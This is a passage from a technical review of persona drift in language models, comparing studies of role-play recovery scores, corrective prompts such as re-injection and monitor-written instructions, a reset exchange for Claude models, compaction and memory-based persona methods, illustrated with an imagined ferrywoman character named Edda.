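A limited search found no test that measures a role-play fine-tuned model before drift, during it and after a correction. The nearest result comes from the main evaluation in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. The researchers trained five simulated users on the chats of five real volunteers and let each one talk freely with 16 models playing ten characters. Two of the models were built for role-play, MiniMax M2-her and the 70-billion-parameter CoSER, which was trained on dialogue from novels. GPT-5.5 then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including "adaptation and recovery", the model's ability to repair a misunderstanding.

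| Model | Type | Persona stability | Adaptation and recovery | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 4.86 | 4.23 | 4.18 |
| Grok 4.3 | General | 4.38 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| MiniMax M2-her | Role-play | 3.55 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| CoSER | Role-play | 3.09 | 1.76 | 2.23 |

CoSER and MiniMax M2-her, both trained for role-play, ranked last and fourth from last among the 16 models on recovery. These rankings don't establish that role-play training harms recovery. The comparison leaves out the Llama model that CoSER was trained from, so we can't tell whether the training raised or lowered its score. The prompt also told every model to reply in Chinese, which may have put CoSER at a disadvantage because it is based on Llama.

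The score also may not measure recovery very specifically. Across the 16 models, its ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for the whole conversation, so the judge may have given better conversations higher marks for everything. Two other judges that rescored a sample agreed only moderately with GPT-5.5 about the whole-conversation rankings, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.53. A model can also repair a misunderstanding without returning to character. If a passenger asks for the early boat and Edda offers the late one, she can correct the mistake politely and score well while sounding nothing like herself.

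Grok 4.3 is the exception in the table, scoring well for persona stability but badly for recovery. This suggests that a character can be steady and still respond poorly when something goes wrong, so developers shouldn't use a stability score in place of a recovery test.

The simulated users learned from people who sometimes corrected a character, so a better analysis could find those corrections in the transcripts and compare the replies before and after each one. But a simulated user could also quit right after Edda replied with a tidy list, leaving her no chance to recover, so this analysis would omit some of the worst failures.

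The planted-reply test by Maiya and colleagues is more encouraging, but it involved no correction, and its personas were all kinds of assistant.

A direct test would compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, using the same character, disturbance and correction. If one model drifts further than the other, their recovery scores won't be comparable, so some conversations should contain the same planted lists for both. Others should let each model make its own mistakes, since those are the ones users will see. The tester could also remove Edda's description in half of the sessions. If the fine-tuned model still returned to playing Edda after a complaint, the persona in its weights would have restored the character, which the conversation history mostly failed to do for Paul.

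Such a test needs many more drifted conversations than the 37 in Fraile Navarro's main experiment. If the original model recovers in 35% of drifted conversations, a tester needs about 96 conversations per model, counting only those in which Edda drifts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

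## What corrective prompts achieve

Leins and colleagues tested several corrective prompts on personas assigned by a prompt. They ran 1,200 conversations, which was enough to compare the corrections. Every corrective prompt slowed drift, but none brought the persona back to its starting level.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played students with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms in 28-turn conversations with a friend played by DeepSeek. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. The judges' average ratings add up to a score between 0 and 54.

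One group of 200 conversations had no correction. The other five groups used one of three kinds of prompt:

- Re-injection repeated the whole persona description.
- A short reminder told the model, in two fixed sentences, to remember the persona in its system prompt and to reflect it naturally.
- A behaviour-specific instruction was different each time. DeepSeek, as a monitor, compared the 18 latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote two to four sentences on what the student should change.

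A monitor for Edda might detect that she is no longer suspicious and prompt the model to have her ask why the traveller wants to go upriver.

Some groups got their prompts on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24. In the others, the software checked the score after turns 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 and sent a prompt only if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The software sent the behaviour-specific instructions only by this second method. Each prompt stayed in the model's context for its next reply, and the software then deleted the prompt.

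| Correction | First score | Last score | Change per four turns after turn 8 | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Re-injection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Re-injection, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
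| Behaviour-specific, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. One likely reason is that a prompt triggered by drift always arrives after the drift has happened. Waiting also used more prompts, with the typical conversation receiving four re-injections or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of prompts, but the method would still need regular ratings from judges, which a fixed schedule doesn't.

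Re-injection did somewhat better than the reminder across all conversations, though the difference wasn't significant when strong and moderate symptoms were analyzed separately. For moderate symptoms, reminders did not differ significantly from no correction. With a reminder, the model has to refer back to a description much earlier in its context, which may be harder when the persona is subtle.

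### Slower drift and actual recovery

The percentages in the table cover only the decline after turn 8, when the first corrective prompts could arrive. Without correction, the score fell by a total of 19.9 points. The rate of decline after turn 8 accounts for about 12 of those, so the score had already fallen roughly 8 points by then, and a persona that recovered would regain those points.

On average, no group returned to its starting level. Even with behaviour-specific instructions, the students ended 7.7 points below their starting level, which was the monitor's target. Their final score, 18.9, is close to where the uncorrected students probably stood at turn 8. The instructions mostly kept a partly drifted persona from drifting further.

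Leins and colleagues also report how scores changed from one rating to the next on the fixed schedule.

| Correction | Average change with a prompt in between | Average change without one |
|---|---|---|
| Re-injection | +0.82 | −5.19 |
| Reminder | −0.55 | −4.77 |

Only re-injection raised the score. If a student has lost 8 points and regains 0.82, Perrier and Bennett's proposed recovery score is about 0.1. The changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.47. If they followed a bell curve, the score would have fallen after about 45% of re-injections.

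The −5.19 average includes the steep fall at the start of each conversation. If that first fall was about 8 points, the two later falls without a prompt averaged about 3.8, still more than the 2.4 points that uncorrected students lost over the same number of turns. This looks like relapse, with the score rising a little after each re-injection and then dropping back.

A follow-up with five re-injections instead of three supports this reading. At turn 24, the students with the denser schedule scored 4.6 points higher, but only they had just received a prompt. By turn 28, when both groups had just received one, the difference was 0.3 points, so the two extra re-injections had left almost no lasting benefit. These were separate runs, so the comparison is approximate.

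The design may hide some short recoveries. Each rating covers two of the student's replies, and the model wrote only the first with the prompt in its context. If Edda answered once in her old manner and then wrote a tidy list, the combined rating would show a small improvement. A tester who wants to measure recovery should rate each reply separately.

### Instructions written from the test items

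The behaviour-specific instructions produced the best result, but the monitor wrote them from the same 18 items that the judges scored. If the rating for restlessness falls from 2 to 0.5, for example, the monitor can tell the student to mention tapping a foot, and the rating will go up. The student then shows more of the listed symptoms but may be no more convincing as a person with ADHD. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They didn't measure whether the conversations still sounded natural.

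The instructions may also have changed the subject more than they restored the persona. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment, most of the apparent drift disappeared when scripted questions repeatedly brought the conversation back to lectures and homework. An instruction to mention unfinished homework could reduce apparent drift in the same way.

It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped. The monitor had the recent conversation, the ratings and the persona description, and it wrote new text for each situation. Nobody tested these parts separately or gave the instructions on a fixed schedule. Because the monitor aimed for the student's first ratings, it would preserve any early mistake, such as Edda being too mild in her first replies.

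A fairer test would base the corrective instructions on half of the items and score the other half. For Edda, the monitor could receive only the ratings for temper and distrust, while the tester scored her plain speech and her ignorance of distant places. If all four improved, the persona would probably be coming back. If only temper and distrust improved, the model would only be following two specific instructions. Having people rate a sample would also help.

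### A correction that also changes models that haven't drifted

Ding and colleagues found that the default assistant persona became more willing to state personal preferences after long coding sessions. To correct this, they inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the probe. One user message reminded the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. Another showed it how to answer a request with only a single command. A scripted reply followed each message.

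The exchange raised the scores of almost all the measured models close to the maximum of 3, which means fully assistant-like. The table gives the average scores for four Claude models.

| Model | After meaningless text | After the coding session | After the session and the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
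| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The correction did more than undo the drift. All four models ended up more assistant-like (last column) than they had been after meaningless text (first column). Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted at all, yet its score rose by 1.84 points, more than Haiku's or Sonnet 4.6's.

The reminder's wording probably explains much of this. The model is told that it has no preferences and is then asked for its favourite programming language. A tester would get a similar result by telling Edda that she distrusts strangers and then asking whether she trusts them.

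Ding and colleagues also tried placebos on Claude Sonnet 5. These had the same four-message form but did not mention the persona. One asked for unit conversions.

| Inserted text | Persona score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebos | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Corrective exchange | 2.91 |
| The same instruction given twice, with no demonstration | 2.99 |

Any orderly exchange helped a little, and the content of the reminder added about 0.9 points over the unit-conversion placebo. The more elaborate exchange did no better than repeating the instruction, although the second copy of the instruction always came right before the probe.

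The placebo improved compliance with output formats about as much as the correction did. The researchers asked for four strict formats, such as a table with an exact header or ten words in reverse order. Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time after a coding session, 90.2% with the corrective exchange and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. Most failures without correction were correct answers wrapped in unrequested code formatting.

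These results suggest that corrective prompts act as a general reset. A new, well-formatted exchange near the end of the context gives the model a recent example to follow, which repairs its formatting whatever the exchange is about. The wording of the reminder then pushes the model towards a particular persona, whether or not it had drifted. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a more assistant-like model, but the same effect could turn Edda, a short-tempered ferrywoman, into a caricature who insults everyone.

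A hundred messages later, the persona score was still near the maximum, while the advantage in format compliance had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 3.3. In contrast, Leins and colleagues' corrections seem to have faded within a few turns. Ding and colleagues left their exchange in the conversation history, while Leins and colleagues deleted each prompt after one reply. Ding and colleagues also pushed models towards their default persona, which should be easier to maintain than a different one. To find out which difference matters, a tester could re-inject Edda's description and delete it in half of the conversations.

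The position of a reminder can matter too. The corrective exchange outperformed the same identity reminder in the system prompt by 0.15 to 0.43 points for all four Claude models. If this holds for characters, a developer should put Edda's reminder near her next reply.

### Compaction doesn't reset the persona

Ding and colleagues found that compacting a long session's history had little effect on drift, with an average change of −0.03 points across 169 compactions.

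They could still have missed a short-lived reset. In their main session, they measured about 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 had developed a large gap within the first 25 steps of that session, so it could have recovered after a compaction and drifted again before the next measurement.

Compaction may be riskier for an assigned character. A summary of Edda's conversation would probably keep the fare and her brother's name but lose the curt replies that show the model how she talks. A developer could preserve her voice by copying a few of her best early lines into the summary word for word.

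### Supplying the persona through memory

Re-injection supplies everything about a character at once, including much that is irrelevant to the next reply. Memory methods try to make the relevant part easier to find. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual description with a structured one that lists the character's core traits and then a set of situations, each with typical cues, emotions and behaviour, and the period of the story it belongs to. The prompt also instructs the model to first ground itself in the core traits, then pick the situation that fits the conversation, stay within what the character can know, and finally reply.

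Edda's description might include an entry for strangers who ask for advice. The cues would include questions about routes and luggage, and the behaviour would be a one-line answer followed by a demand for payment. This could help with the questions that made her drift, because the prompt would link them to a way of answering. The method needs no search software or training, because everything stays in the prompt.

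The researchers tested the structured prompt with characters from 16 English and Chinese novels. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies on eight qualities, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match human ratings. Compared with an ordinary narrative description, the structured prompt raised the average scores of seven small models by 0.17 to 0.50 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of two larger models hardly changed, going from 8.08 to 8.07 for Qwen3-Max and from 8.11 to 8.13 for GLM-4.7.

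Wang, You and colleagues report averages for three of the small models in which scores for keeping to the core persona and for writing a natural reply rose by 0.26 to 0.37. Scores for choosing the right situation and for respecting the limits of the character's knowledge rose by only 0.01 to 0.13. This seems at odds with their statement that the gains were often concentrated in those last two abilities. The structure seems to help, but perhaps not by improving recall of the right memory at the right time.

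The model writes only one reply in each test, after a short dialogue from a novel, and the researchers say their tests don't cover drift over long conversations. A structured description could still lose influence by turn 50, as an ordinary one does.

*FictionRAG* (2026) is designed for long stories. According to Leins and colleagues, it stores different kinds of persona knowledge in separate memories and uses failed replies to trigger corrections. They report that it made personas substantially more stable.

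Some systems also update the persona as they go. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a digital twin of a user whose memory holds the persona's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. The system periodically refreshes this memory and gives it to the model with only the recent conversation, which keeps the context short. But each refresh adds newly expressed beliefs and preferences. If Edda drifts and tells a traveller that she loves helping people plan their trips, such a system might save that as part of her persona, and every later refresh would then reinforce the drift. A developer could reduce this risk by locking the original traits and letting the system add only events and promises.

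### Choosing a correction

Before choosing a correction, a developer should check that the persona description still reaches the model on every turn. When the software had dropped Paul's description, restoring it worked every time, while arguing with the agent usually failed.

The developer should also check that there is drift to correct. The evidence is mixed even for coding. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding chats, while Ding and colleagues found clear drift in coding sessions. Length alone can't explain the disagreement, because some of the models Ding and colleagues tested had changed within the first few steps. The two groups also used different measures. Lu and colleagues measured activations, and Ding and colleagues measured answers to personal questions.

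The table compares the corrections that need no access to the model's weights or activations.

| Correction | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Two sentences each time | Slowed drift by 22% to 27%, with no significant effect on moderate personas |
| Re-injection on a fixed schedule | The full description each time | Slowed drift by 35%, with a small rise after each prompt |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | Regular ratings and a monitor model | Slowed drift by 87%, scored on the items used to write the instructions |
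| Corrective exchange left in the history | About 78 tokens, once | Large and lasting effect on the default assistant persona |
| Structured description | A longer prompt and some careful writing | Small gains in single replies from small models |

For a character such as Edda, re-injection on a fixed schedule seems the best place to start. It is simple and needs no judges, and Leins and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for similar simulations. Behaviour-specific instructions are worth trying if someone can check the results with different items or human raters. A developer who can run the model directly could also consider activation capping, and one who can train it could reward consistency over whole conversations. None of these studies compared either method with corrective prompts on the same character, so it is unclear how much more they would help.

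### The controls that a claim of recovery needs

Suppose Edda's temper, rated from 0 to 10, was 7 at turn 5 and has fallen to 4 by turn 50. The tester re-injects her description, and her next reply scores 8. Any recovery test needs an uncorrected copy, a placebo and a later measurement. Here the tester should also give the same prompt to an Edda who hasn't drifted.

| Condition | Before | Next reply | Ten turns later |
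|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted, re-injection | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Drifted, no correction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drifted, placebo of the same length | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Not drifted, re-injection | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Neither an unaided return nor the interruption explains most of the gain. The undrifted Edda also jumps to 8, which shows that the prompt briefly makes her more bad-tempered than usual. Ten turns later, both versions that received the description are back at 7. These results would support a claim of recovery.

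Other results would support weaker claims. If both versions ended at 9, the prompt would have imposed a new, angrier persona, much as Ding and colleagues' exchange made every Claude model in the table more assistant-like. If the corrected Edda stayed at 4 while the uncorrected one fell further to 2, the prompt would have stopped the drift but not reversed it.

Leins and colleagues included an uncorrected group and several later ratings, but no placebo and no undrifted persona. Ding and colleagues included all four controls, though not all on the same model, and tested only the default assistant persona. A test that combines all four controls is still needed for an assigned character such as Edda.
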